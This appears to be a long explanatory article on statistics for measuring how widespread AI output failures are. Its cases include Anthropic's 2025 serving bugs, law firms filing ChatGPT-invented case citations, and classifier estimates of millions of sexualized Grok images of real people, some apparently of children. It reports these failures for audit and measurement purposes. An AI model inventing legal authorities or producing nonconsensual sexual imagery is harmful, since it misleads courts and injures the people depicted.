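Sticky routing also makes a sample of answers less informative. Suppose an investigator checks 300 answers by drawing 60 conversations at random and reading five answers from each. If the first answer in a conversation came from a healthy server, the other four probably did too, so they add little new evidence.

Statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. Let m be the number of outputs checked in each conversation and r the correlation between two outputs from the same conversation. Outputs from the same conversation are no more alike than outputs from different conversations when r = 0, and are either all faulty or all free of the fault when r = 1.

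If each output has variance v, the total for m independent outputs has variance mv. Correlation adds rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which gives mv + m(m − 1)rv. Dividing by mv gives the formula in PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect*, a statistics tutorial:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent outputs that would be equally informative. The last column below uses that number in the formula for a clean sample. The result is approximate when r is between 0 and 1.

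| r | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound if all 300 are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 71 | 4.1% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 60 | 4.9% |

The investigator can't tell from a clean sample which row applies, because estimating r requires some faulty outputs. She can safely use the last row, which counts each conversation once and holds for any r if conversations are about equally long. Or she can read one answer from each of 300 conversations, which restores the 1% bound but requires learning the background of 240 more conversations.

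The UN Statistics Division's *Household Sample Surveys in Developing and Transition Countries* combines the effects of clustering, stratification and weighting in the calculation. An investigator who gives some outputs more weight because they could do more harm would need to allow for that weighting as well as for clustering.

The same correlation makes a targeted search easier, because the best place to look for more misrouted answers is the rest of a conversation that already contains one.

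### Why the evaluations missed it

Anthropic tests its models on benchmarks, has engineers make spot checks, and releases changes to a small group first. It admitted that these evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

The early routing fault would have been hard to see in a benchmark score. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of questions correctly, and misrouting affects 0.8% of all questions. Even if every misrouted answer that would have been right became wrong, the score would fall by only 0.64 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. Detecting the fall with 80% probability would take two runs of about 62,000 different questions each.

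A larger test on the wrong servers wouldn't have helped, because the fault was in how live requests reached them. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems for this reason. Breaking down the results by server type would make the fault much easier to see, because the special servers would score badly on their own even if they received little traffic.

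OpenAI tried something similar when users complained about Codex, its programming assistant. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team tested Codex on each type of hardware and found slightly worse performance on some older machines. The team also modeled how many users kept using the product each hour, based on hardware, software version and other features of their requests. The model gave the finding some support, and OpenAI removed the machines.

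### Conversations that engineers could not read

Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers can see users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The company said the limits kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. The controls protect users, but they can leave engineers with a sampling frame made up largely of complaints.

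An investigator can establish some of the scope without reading any conversations. Records of the time, model, platform and server are enough to count exposed requests, if the organization still has them. For the corruption fault, a program could search stored English conversations for unexpected Thai or Chinese characters and return only daily totals. That count would include conversations in which the user had asked for a translation, and it would miss corrupted code, so someone would still have to read a small sample with the users' permission. Users who give permission may differ from those who refuse, so the investigator should report how many refused.

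Feedback is more useful when it includes a record of its origin. OpenAI changed the feedback command in Codex so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. If reports cluster on one machine, investigators know where to sample.

### Why a replay could not clear an answer

An engineer with permission to read a doubtful answer could not reliably test for the selection fault by rerunning the prompt, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The fault appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). It also changed with the operations that ran before or after it and with whether debugging tools were on.

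If replaying the prompt produced another bad output, that would show the fault was real. Good outputs would show only that it hadn't occurred under the new conditions, even after 50 more runs on a lightly loaded test server.

Healthy servers give varying answers too, even when engineers turn off the random choice of tokens. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to changing server load. The load determines the batch size, which can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The chips round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different result and change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. A replay that differs from the original therefore doesn't prove a fault either.

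Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, offer a better test, with the Anthropic incident as one of their motivating examples. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the provider saved the *seed*, the number that generates the noise, a checker can recreate the noise exactly. The checker then feeds the saved conversation through trusted software and calculates, for each token,

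(score + noise for the token the checker would choose) − (score + noise for the token the user received).

The difference is zero when the two tokens match, as more than 98% do on healthy servers. A large difference means the server chose a token it should have rejected. The selection fault should have produced a large difference whenever it dropped the most likely token, unless the trusted software had the same bug.

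In the experiments, the method needed a few hundred tokens to detect a model heavily compressed to save memory, and 1,000 to 5,000 to detect subtler changes. It can therefore judge a day of a server's output more reliably than one short answer. It also checks only whether the software served the model correctly, so it would not catch a scribe that invents a physical examination while running on a healthy server.

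### Rolling back Sonnet 4 without proof

Anthropic confirmed the selection fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on September 4. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 despite extensive investigation, but also rolled back that model as a precaution.

This decision was sensible because Sonnet 4 had received a change that Anthropic knew to be harmful elsewhere, and failing to reproduce such an erratic fault was weak evidence that it was absent. Undoing the change also had little downside. Anthropic later replaced the approximate method with an exact one and described the loss of efficiency as minor.

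Waiting for a diagnosis could have taken a long time. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 70 resolved silent errors in two popular open-source programs for running language models. In one recent case, an error cut a model's accuracy on a benchmark by nearly 30%, and developers spent months on wrong explanations. The paper's diagnostic tool compares the suspect program's intermediate calculations with those of a trusted one, and its first answer was right in 80% of tests. But the tool has to reproduce the error while it collects those calculations, which Anthropic couldn't do.

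The rollback protected later users but did not show what had happened to earlier ones. A fall in complaints could not show this either. Anthropic ended the corruption fault on September 2 and began fixing the routing fault on September 4, so any improvement in Sonnet 4 that week could have come from those fixes.

Anthropic said in its September 9 notice that the second issue affected some Sonnet 4 requests, but in the postmortem it said only that the selection fault could have affected them. Anthropic may have first blamed the selection fault for damage that the corruption fault caused. Until someone finds better evidence, an investigator should keep these requests in the population as exposed, with an unknown failure rate, rather than count them as faulty or clean.

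### What later incident reports disclose

When a service fails visibly, the provider can usually report the scope within hours. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) gives an error rate of about 10% for all Sonnet and Opus models over 37 minutes on June 16, then an average of 10% for Opus 4.8 alone over the next 80 minutes. OpenAI (2026) reported that successful ChatGPT requests fell by about 35% during the worst five minutes of a failure on February 12.

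Reports about poor answers are often vaguer. In May 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.5 was "performing worse for some users" and declared the problem resolved two days later, according to Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of the status notice. The notice doesn't give a cause or the share of users affected.

According to Tibo, the 2025 Codex investigation found that a bug making the assistant switch languages mid-answer affected less than 0.25% of sessions. This share of sessions can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figures of 0.8% of requests or 30% of users. If sessions were independent, a rate of 0.25% would reach 22% of people who had 100 sessions each.

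After a new wave of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) again traced them to three separate changes, though this time only the first two overlapped. Anthropic's internal use and evaluations had not reproduced the problems at first. Unlike in 2025, Anthropic did not publish the share of requests or users affected. It gave the dates, models and products for each change, and said that customers who used Claude directly through its API were unaffected.

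One of the three faults was a bug that, from March 26 to April 10, affected Claude Code sessions with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 that had been idle for more than an hour. When the user returned, the software deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, and it kept doing so on every turn for the rest of the session. These details are more useful to an individual than a percentage would be, because a programmer who remembers Claude becoming forgetful after a long break can work out whether this bug was a likely cause. Anthropic could count the exposed sessions from their timestamps, without reading the conversations.

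Anthropic reset the usage limits of all its subscribers, so it did not have to identify those affected. The reset addressed the complaint about allowances running out, since the bug had probably been using them up faster. It did not address code that Claude had written after losing its earlier reasoning. To find that code, programmers would have to return to the sessions they had left idle and check what Claude changed afterward.

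## Butler Snow's false citations: a full check of a chosen set of filings

Users of Claude Code had to work out for themselves which sessions to recheck. A law firm that has filed a false citation can check its past work more easily, because courts keep every filing and a reviewer can look up each case it cites. In 2025, the law firm Butler Snow checked every citation in a chosen set of its past filings and found no more false ones. This strongly suggests that those filings contain no other false citations, but it is only weak evidence about the rest of the firm's work.

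### Five citations in two motions

In Johnson v. Dunn, Butler Snow was defending Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system, against a lawsuit by Frankie Johnson, a prisoner in the state. In May 2025, the firm filed two motions, one asking to question Johnson under oath and one demanding documents and answers from him. Johnson's lawyers looked up the cited cases and told the court that several appeared to be invented. Judge Anna Manasco ran her own searches and couldn't find them either.

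In its first response to the court, Butler Snow (2025) explained that Matthew Reeves, a partner, had used ChatGPT to find cases supporting legal points he already believed were well established. He added the cases to drafts by a colleague, William Cranford, who filed both motions. Neither checked the citations.

The *Sanctions Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama lists five false citations, four in the first motion and one in the second. Two of the cases didn't exist. The other three citations used the names of real cases that didn't support the motion's point. One of these, *United States v. Baker*, is an appeal about a criminal sentence. Its volume and page numbers each differ by one digit from those in the motion, so a reviewer who compared only the numbers might have taken the false citation for a typing error.

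### The filings that Butler Snow checked

The first two searches were small and found no more false citations. At a hearing on May 21, William Lunsford, who led the practice group, said he had spent about four hours checking emails and drafts that Reeves had circulated. The firm's general counsel reported a check of the other filings in Johnson's case and nine filings from three other cases.

The firm then widened the search and reported the result 12 days later in a supplemental response (Butler Snow, 2025). The set to be checked was every filing on which any of five lawyers had appeared since April 1, 2023, in Alabama's federal courts or the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama. The lawyers were Reeves, Cranford, Lunsford, Daniel Chism and Lynette Potter. Potter had not worked on the case, but Cranford had put her name on the second motion by mistake.

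The set of filings starts on the date the lawyers on the case joined Butler Snow. Reeves told the court that he had used AI products since about March 2024. If he remembered correctly, the set starts 11 months before the fault could have begun. It doesn't cover the four months between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the lawyers joining the firm.

The search found 52 dockets (the court's files for individual cases), 40 of which contained citations. Butler Snow's lawyers checked every citation in those 40. The firm also paid another law firm, Morgan Lewis, to check the same dockets using its own procedures. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. Neither firm found another fabricated citation.

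### What counted as a false citation

Butler Snow counted a citation as false if the source didn't exist, or if AI appeared to have invented the legal point, "as distinguished from likely human error". Reviewers can check the first condition by searching a legal database. The second requires them to judge the cause of an error from the error itself, but a lawyer's misdescription of a case looks much the same as a chatbot's.

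The definition therefore excluded any error that a reviewer attributed to a person. The response doesn't give the number excluded, which could be none or dozens. It would have been better to record every citation that failed to support its point, sort the errors by likely cause, and report the count for each.

Morgan Lewis's result partly fills this gap. Its lawyers found no invented citations and no real source cited for a point it didn't support. Butler Snow's summary of that result makes no exception for human error, but it doesn't mention invented quotations. A brief can cite a real case for a point the case supports and still include an invented quotation from it.

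### Testing "an isolated event"

Butler Snow concluded from the reviews and the lawyers' sworn statements that the false citations were "an isolated event". The auditors' rule for anomalies would require proof that the cause didn't affect the remaining items. The firm came close to proving this for the filings it chose to check. It checked all of them, so there is no sampling error, and the only remaining doubts are whether the reviewers missed false citations or used a definition that excluded some.

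The firm also made a narrower claim, that these two motions appeared to be the only ones in which the lawyers on the case had submitted AI-invented citations to an Alabama federal court. The review supports that claim much better than the general phrase "isolated event", because it leaves out several groups of documents:

- The five lawyers' filings in other courts. Lunsford was due at a hearing in a Georgia case the day after the one in Alabama. Legal Tech News' *After Judge Boots Butler Snow Attys Over Faulty Citations* (2025) reports that the three lawyers whom Manasco later sanctioned had also worked on a similar case for Maryland's state government.
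- Filings by the firm's other lawyers, of whom there were more than 340.
- Documents that never reached a court docket, such as legal advice to clients.

Other courts may also have received filings with errors. Law360's *Miss. Judge Declines New Sanctions Over AI Citations* describes a Mississippi judge who dealt with AI errors in one federal district after another court had already imposed sanctions for separate errors in a neighboring district. The two sets of errors dated from around the same time, so a search limited to one district would have missed the errors in the other.

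Butler Snow chose which filings to check based on the suspected cause of the false citations. If the cause was Reeves's use of ChatGPT, the documents he worked on were at risk, and it made sense to start with his practice group. But the hearing suggested that a lack of checking was a second cause. Cranford said he didn't normally check citations added by Reeves or Lunsford, and Lunsford said the group often reused authorities from earlier briefs. If other groups at the firm also left senior lawyers' additions unchecked, their filings could have contained false citations whenever a senior lawyer used a chatbot.

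The review also could not show how often the lawyers had used ChatGPT, because a correct citation from a chatbot looks like any other. Four of the five swore that they had never used a public chatbot to find citations for a court, and Reeves swore that he had done so only for these two motions. The clean result gives those statements some indirect support. Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message* repeats research findings that general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 88% of legal queries, compared with 17% to 33% for specialist legal tools. If 58% of a chatbot's citations were false, the chance that ten unchecked ones would all be correct is 0.42^10, or about 1 in 6,000. If 17% were false, the chance would be about 16%. These estimates are rough because the research measured answers to queries, not citations, but regular unchecked use of ChatGPT would probably have left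 false citations in the 330 filings. Occasional use of a specialist tool might not have, and the sworn statements covered only public chatbots.

### Why 0.125% is the wrong figure

Someone who knows the rule of three might see 2,400 clean citations and calculate an upper bound of

3 / 2,400 = 0.125%.

That calculation would be right if Morgan Lewis had drawn 2,400 citations at random from a much larger population. But its lawyers checked every citation in the frame, so there was no unchecked remainder to estimate. Citations outside the frame had no chance of selection, so the bound doesn't apply to them either. If the rest of the firm had filed another 100,000 citations in the same period (an invented number), applying the 0.125% bound would give a maximum of 125 false ones, but the review provides no basis for that or any other limit.

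Even for a random sample, an upper bound of 0.125% would be too low if the reviewers had drawn whole filings or dockets, because false citations come in clusters. Reeves put four in a single paragraph. If each filing counts as one draw, 330 clean filings give an upper bound of 0.9% on the share of filings with false citations, and if each docket counts as one, 40 clean dockets give an upper bound of 7.2% of dockets.

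The rest of the firm plausibly had a lower rate of false citations, if the review covered the lawyers most likely to have filed them. In Michigan, the first group reviewed did turn out to be the worst. A random sample of filings by the other lawyers would have tested this. An upper bound of 1% would have required 299 clean filings. At the Morgan Lewis review's average of about seven citations per filing, those would have contained around 2,200 citations, slightly less work than Morgan Lewis did.

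### What a second review adds

Butler Snow instead had the second team check the same dockets again, which reduces the risk of missed errors. If each team misses 20% of false citations, and the misses are independent, both teams will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). A second firm also has less reason to overlook an embarrassing result, although Butler Snow was paying it.

Both reviews covered the same 40 dockets, so they were independent only in how they checked the citations. If Butler Snow had overlooked a docket, or wrongly classed one of the other 12 as having no citations to check, both teams would have missed any false citations in it.

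When two independent reviews do find errors, the overlap between them can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. The method is called *capture-recapture*, after the way ecologists count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the first team finds 20 false citations, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, so it seems to catch about 60% of false citations. If its 15 are 60% of the total, the total is 25. In general, if the teams find A and B errors, with C in common, the estimated total is

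A × B / C = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25.

The two teams found 23 different false citations between them (20 + 15 − 12), so they probably both missed about two.

If both teams find nothing, the formula gives 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. A common correction adds 1 to each number and subtracts 1 from the result, which here gives an estimate of zero. But the estimate would be zero whether the teams had read every case or none. The method uses the errors reviewers find to estimate how good they are at finding them, so it can't do this when they find none.

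Measuring the reviewers' skill then requires a separate test. Butler Snow could have planted 20 false citations in the copies it gave each team, without telling the reviewers which they were. A team that found all 20 would have a miss rate below 14%, at 95% confidence. If two teams each miss less than 22% and their misses are independent, there is less than a 5% chance that both would miss any given false citation. Two clean reviews would then be good evidence that the frame contained no more. The five known false citations couldn't be used for this test because the reviewers had read about them.

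The planted citations should include difficult ones such as *Baker*, since two teams are likely to miss the same difficult errors. Such shared misses also make capture-recapture estimates too low. If there are 100 false citations, 50 to cases that don't exist and 50 to real cases that don't support the point, each team might find 95% of the first kind and 40% of the second. On average, each would find 67.5 and they would have about 53 in common, so the estimated total would be about 86. The teams would find about 82 between them, so the estimate would imply that both teams missed the same four, when they actually missed the same 18. Estimating each kind separately would give the correct totals in this example, 50 and 50.

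### How the judge used the review

On July 23, 2025, Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the bodies that license lawyers. She released Chism, Potter and the firm without sanction. In her order, she cited the results of the independent investigation as her reason for not suspending the three from practice in the Northern District of Alabama.

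The judge's use of the evidence was reasonable, because she had to decide whether the three lawyers were a danger to other cases in her district, and the review had covered their filings there since 2023. She recorded Butler Snow's view that the event was isolated, but her decision didn't require her to find that the rest of the firm's work was free of false citations.

Manasco gave less weight to claims that were not backed by a search. Lunsford had declared that in more than ten years of working with Reeves, this was the only time he had known Reeves to add a citation without validating it. She pointed out that Lunsford described no practice of checking Reeves's citations, so he had no basis for the claim.

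Her sanctions also reached cases outside the set the firm chose to check. According to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*, the three lawyers had to send the order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending state and federal case in which they were counsel of record. An opposing lawyer in Georgia or Maryland who received it would have had good reason to check the citations in that case. Like a general lookback, this requirement reaches many people with little effort, but it relies on them to do the checking.

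### Who searched, and who found more, in 2026

In three legal disputes that drew attention in 2026, nobody reported a search as thorough as Butler Snow's.

| Case | Who found the first errors | Who set the scope of the search that followed | Who found further errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner v. State Farm | The homeowner's lawyers | The lawyer who had used AI, within that lawsuit | No later finds reported |
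| Kjoller and related prosecutions | A trial court | The district attorney's office | Public defenders and other defense lawyers |
| Suit against Nevada brothels | The opposing side | The lawyers who had filed the brief | The opposing side and the judge |

The State Farm case concerned repairs to a California house after a fire. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* reports that the homeowner's lawyers found nonexistent cases, quotations and holdings in the insurer's motions. Jacquelene Robinson, one of State Farm's outside lawyers, then confirmed seven nonexistent cases across eight filings, and some wrong case titles and quotations. She had used an AI tool called Irys, wrongly believing that it was linked to the legal database Westlaw and that it checked its own citations.

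That count covers one lawsuit. Robinson's mistake about Irys could have affected any other filing she used the tool for, so the natural set to check is everything she drafted with it, for any client. State Farm said it was reviewing what had happened but didn't answer questions about how many outside law firms represent it.

The prosecutions in Nevada County, California, show how a check limited to one lawyer's filings can miss false citations. In *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order*, Santina, White and colleagues (2026) identify six briefs with fabricated citations in four criminal cases. This is one side's account, since they represent Kyle Kjoller, a defendant in one of the cases, and were asking for sanctions. The first brief to come to light was by a prosecutor, Amelia Vogt, and a trial court raised it with her office on August 28, 2025. If the office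 had then checked only Vogt's filings, it would have missed the other three cases, which a different prosecutor, Madison Maxwell, handled.

The office says its supervisors did tell staff to check all their past filings. But a brief Maxwell had filed on August 13 stayed on the docket uncorrected, though only one of its 12 authorities was both real and accurately cited throughout. She filed the brief in Kjoller's case, which cited three nonexistent cases, a week after the court's warning. Santina and colleagues say that by March 2026 a trial court, public defenders and other defense lawyers had found every brief with fabricated citations, and the prosecutors had found none.

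The office later reviewed 18 months of its briefs and reported only minor citation issues, which it did not attribute to AI. This review was broader than Butler Snow's in one respect, because it wasn't limited to named lawyers. But the office didn't explain how it did the review, how many citations it checked or how it decided that the errors were minor, so a court has little reason to rely on the result. Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* also recounts that the office had earlier denied using AI in briefs whose citations, it admitted in February 2026, bore "all the markings" of AI hallucinations.

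In August 2026, an appeals court appointed a judge to investigate. Maxwell had just accused her supervisor of refusing to let her immediately tell the courts and defense lawyers about the errors, according to Khari Johnson's *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026). She also said she still couldn't be certain which errors were her own drafting mistakes. If the person who wrote a brief can't separate human errors from AI errors, an outside reviewer will struggle to apply a definition like Butler Snow's.

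The third case shows that even a search of a single document can miss errors. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, was representing a woman who had sued several Nevada brothels. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, quotes Judge Andrew Gordon's account of a motion that a local lawyer had prepared using AI. After the opposing side pointed out the false citations, the woman's lawyers filed a reply containing misquotations, which the opposing side also identified. Her lawyers then filed an amended motion that was supposed to correct everything, but it still cited one case that didn't exist and another that didn't address the point. The motion's main argument relied on both.

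Six of the group's lawyers were on the case, and one told the judge that they hadn't read the opposing brief that listed the errors. Even if they had, correcting only the listed errors would have missed any that the opponent hadn't noticed. One motion contains few enough citations for a lawyer to look up all of them, probably within a day.

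## The Grok image estimates: sampling millions of outputs with an AI classifier

No outsider could check every image that Grok posted on X in early January 2026. Grok is an AI chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with a public account on his social network, X. In late December 2025, X added a one-click feature that let users have Grok edit any posted photo. Within days Grok had posted more than four million images, many of them sexualized pictures of real people. X limited the feature to paying users around January 9 and announced further restrictions on January 14.

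Outside researchers used AI classifiers to estimate how many of the images were sexualized. Two estimates published on January 22 differ by 1.2 million images. Sampling error explains very little of that gap. Most of it comes from differences in what each group counted, and classifier errors could account for another few hundred thousand images.

### Two estimates, 1.2 million images apart

The higher figure comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group drew 20,000 images at random and classified them with an AI tool. The lower figure comes from a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They used one model to find images of women and another to classify images as sexual or not, then checked a selection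 by hand.

| | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 29–January 8 | December 31–January 8 |
| Images Grok posted on X | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Images classified | 20,000, at random | 525,000, from January 1–7 |
| Whose images count | People of any age or gender | Women |
| What counts | Photorealistic images with sexual content or revealing clothing, including swimwear | Images that a model judged to be sexual |
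| Sexualized share | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | At least 1.8 million |

The random sample contained 12,995 sexualized images. The ordinary 95% margin on that share is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) = 0.0066,

or 0.66 percentage points. That is about 30,000 images either way, a small fraction of the gap.

The same sample contained 101 sexualized images of people who appeared to be children, which scales up to about 23,000. Chance affects this estimate much more because it is based on 101 images rather than 12,995. A count of 101 is compatible with an expected count of 82 to 123, so the 95% range is about 19,000 to 28,000.

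People who quote such a figure tend to drop the range, and sometimes the definition too. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, refers to "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images. But 23,000 is the middle of the range, so the true number could easily be lower. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted swimwear images, and it did not determine which of the images it counted amounted to abuse material.

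### What each group counted

The higher estimate covers two more days, but those days added only about 200,000 images. The restriction to women matters more, and a third outside count gives a rough idea of how much more. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report by the research group AI Forensics, used Google's Gemini model to label 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1. Gemini classed 53% of them as showing people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

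| Step | Sexualized images |
|---|---|
| Higher estimate | 3.0 million |
| Apply its 65% to the 4.4 million images of the shorter period | 2.9 million |
| Keep only women, at 81% | 2.3 million |
| Lower estimate | 1.8 million |

This leaves about half a million images. Some of them are probably images of women in swimwear that the Times's model did not class as sexual. The Times also describes its estimate as conservative, so a stricter threshold may explain the rest. The split is approximate because the 81% comes from a mostly earlier week, but chance would play only a minor role with any reasonable figure.

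Bouchaud's figures also suggest that the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Women in minimal clothing made up 43% of all the images in that count (0.53 × 0.81), close to the Times's 41%.

The counts of children disagree more. Bouchaud manually reviewed the images that Gemini had classed as showing people aged 18 or younger, and found 30 in minimal clothing. That is less than a third of the 101 in the other sample of 20,000, and chance alone would almost never produce such a difference. The two studies covered different weeks and used different age limits and definitions. The range of 19,000 to 28,000 does not account for these differences, so the real uncertainty is wider.

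None of these counts measures how many images Grok made without the consent of the person shown. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not collect the users' requests or the original photos, so it could not tell an edited photo of a real person from an invented one. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) still calls all 3 million images deepfakes in its headline. According to the article's summary, the analysis covered only images posted publicly on X. Users could also make images privately on Grok's separate app and website, and nobody outside the company could sample those.

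A later study used a much narrower definition and got a much lower rate. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had made an image. They counted a conversation only if the user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied, and about 3% met that definition. X's restrictions may well have helped, but comparing this rate with the 65% from January can't establish that, because the definition changed along with the date. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and draw no conclusion about the trend.

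### What an F1 score of 95% leaves open

So far the calculations have treated the classifiers as if they made no mistakes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reports that its AI tool had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines two measures: *precision*, the share of flagged images that really are sexualized, and *recall*, the share of sexualized images that the tool flags. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

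Many combinations of precision and recall give an F1 score of 95%. If the tool never flagged a harmless image but missed 9.5% of the sexualized ones, the true total would be about 3.3 million. If it missed none but 9.5% of its flags were wrong, the true total would be about 2.7 million. The score is therefore compatible with an error of 300,000 images in either direction, ten times the sampling margin. A larger sample would not reduce this error, but publishing precision and recall separately would have helped a lot.

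### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An investigator who knows a classifier's false positive and false negative rates can correct the total. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard method in 1978, for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges.

Let p be the true failure rate, m the miss rate and f the *false-alarm rate*, the share of good outputs that the classifier flags as faulty. Flags come from two places. Faulty outputs make up a share p of the total, and the classifier flags 1 − m of them. Good outputs make up 1 − p, and it flags f of those. The flagged share q is therefore

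q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Collecting the terms in p gives q − f = p(1 − m − f), and so

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f).

When a fault is common, correcting for the classifier's errors often changes the estimate only slightly. If the tool in the January study had missed 5% of sexualized images and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the corrected estimate would be about 67% instead of 65%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel.

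When a fault is rare, a classifier's false alarms can far outnumber the cases it misses. Suppose the random sample of 20,000 contained 101 sexualized images of children, or 0.5%, and a classifier missed 10% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other images. It would flag 91 of the 101, along with 199 other images. Counting all 290 as correct would give a rate of 1.45% and an estimated total of 67,000 images instead of 23,000. The estimate is too high because the 1% false-alarm rate applies to nearly the whole sample, while the 90% detection rate applies to only 101 images.

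The correction gives the right answer, (0.0145 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.01) = 0.5%, but only if the investigator knows the false-alarm rate precisely. If she believed it was 0.8%, she would estimate 34,000 images, and if 1.2%, 13,000. To measure a 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points, people would have to check about 9,500 harmless images. Checking the 290 flagged images takes far less work and removes the false alarms.

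The Center for Countering Digital Hate checked the images of children by hand. That check didn't correct for any images the AI part of the process had missed, so if there were some, the count of 101 is too low.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, measures rare policy violations. The company samples what users saw, uses an AI model to label the sample, and estimates the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. When that share is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. The team therefore writes its instructions to the model mainly to reduce false alarms. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches a tenth of the measured share.

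Counting views also measures something different from counting images. A picture seen by a million people gets a million times the weight of one seen by a single person. This weighting suits an estimate of public exposure, but it works less well for estimating the effect on the people pictured.

### Where the correction fails

Small validation sets are a common weakness. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI judge decided whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, but with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. When the judge flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs, the formula gives a negative rate, which the study replaces with zero. That zero means only that the flags can't be distinguished from false alarms.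 The study sensibly includes the uncertainty in both error rates in its final ranges.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If the judge misses 60% of faults and wrongly flags 30% of good outputs, the formula's denominator is 0.1, so any error in the flagged share is multiplied by ten.

The judge's error rates can be measured once and reused only if it makes mistakes at the same rate on the new material. The clinics could not safely apply a miss rate measured on notes from before the June update to notes from after it, because the new version may make mistakes that are harder to spot. Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by sending people a random part of each day's sample, so that the error rates always come from current material.

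### AI on everything, people on a random part

*Two-phase checking* needs no error rates from elsewhere. The AI classifier goes through every output, and people then check some of the outputs it flagged and some of those it passed. The estimate is the same sum as for Michigan's two groups of fraud cases:

total = flagged × share confirmed + unflagged × share missed.

The method suits investigations because it also produces a list of images to check. The January sample identified 101 images of children but did not locate the roughly 23,000 others estimated to be among the 4.6 million. *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026) reports that 29 of the 101 were still public on January 15, so removing the rest mattered. At that rate, about 6,700 were still public across X. With the error rates in the example above, a classifier run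 over all 4.6 million images would flag about 67,000, or 1.5%. Trained staff could review that many, and would find nine-tenths of the images they were looking for.

Fontana and colleagues used a version of this method, and their figures show that false positives are one source of its uncertainty. An open AI model, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 of 50,041 conversations, or 5.3%. One person read all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526 of them (58%), which lowered the estimate to 3.05%.

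The model did not flag the other 47,398 conversations, and people read only 100 of them. It may have missed more cases than Fontana and colleagues think. They rely on its recall of about 98% on a test set of 200 conversations, but half of that set came from flagged conversations, which were only 5% of the collection. A recall of 98% on that set means about one missed case among its 100 unflagged conversations, each of which represents 474 in the collection. One miss therefore suggests about 470 missed cases in the collection and is compatible with as many as 2,200. With these missed cases included, the best estimate of the rate is nearer 4% than 3%, and the rate could be as high as 7.5%.

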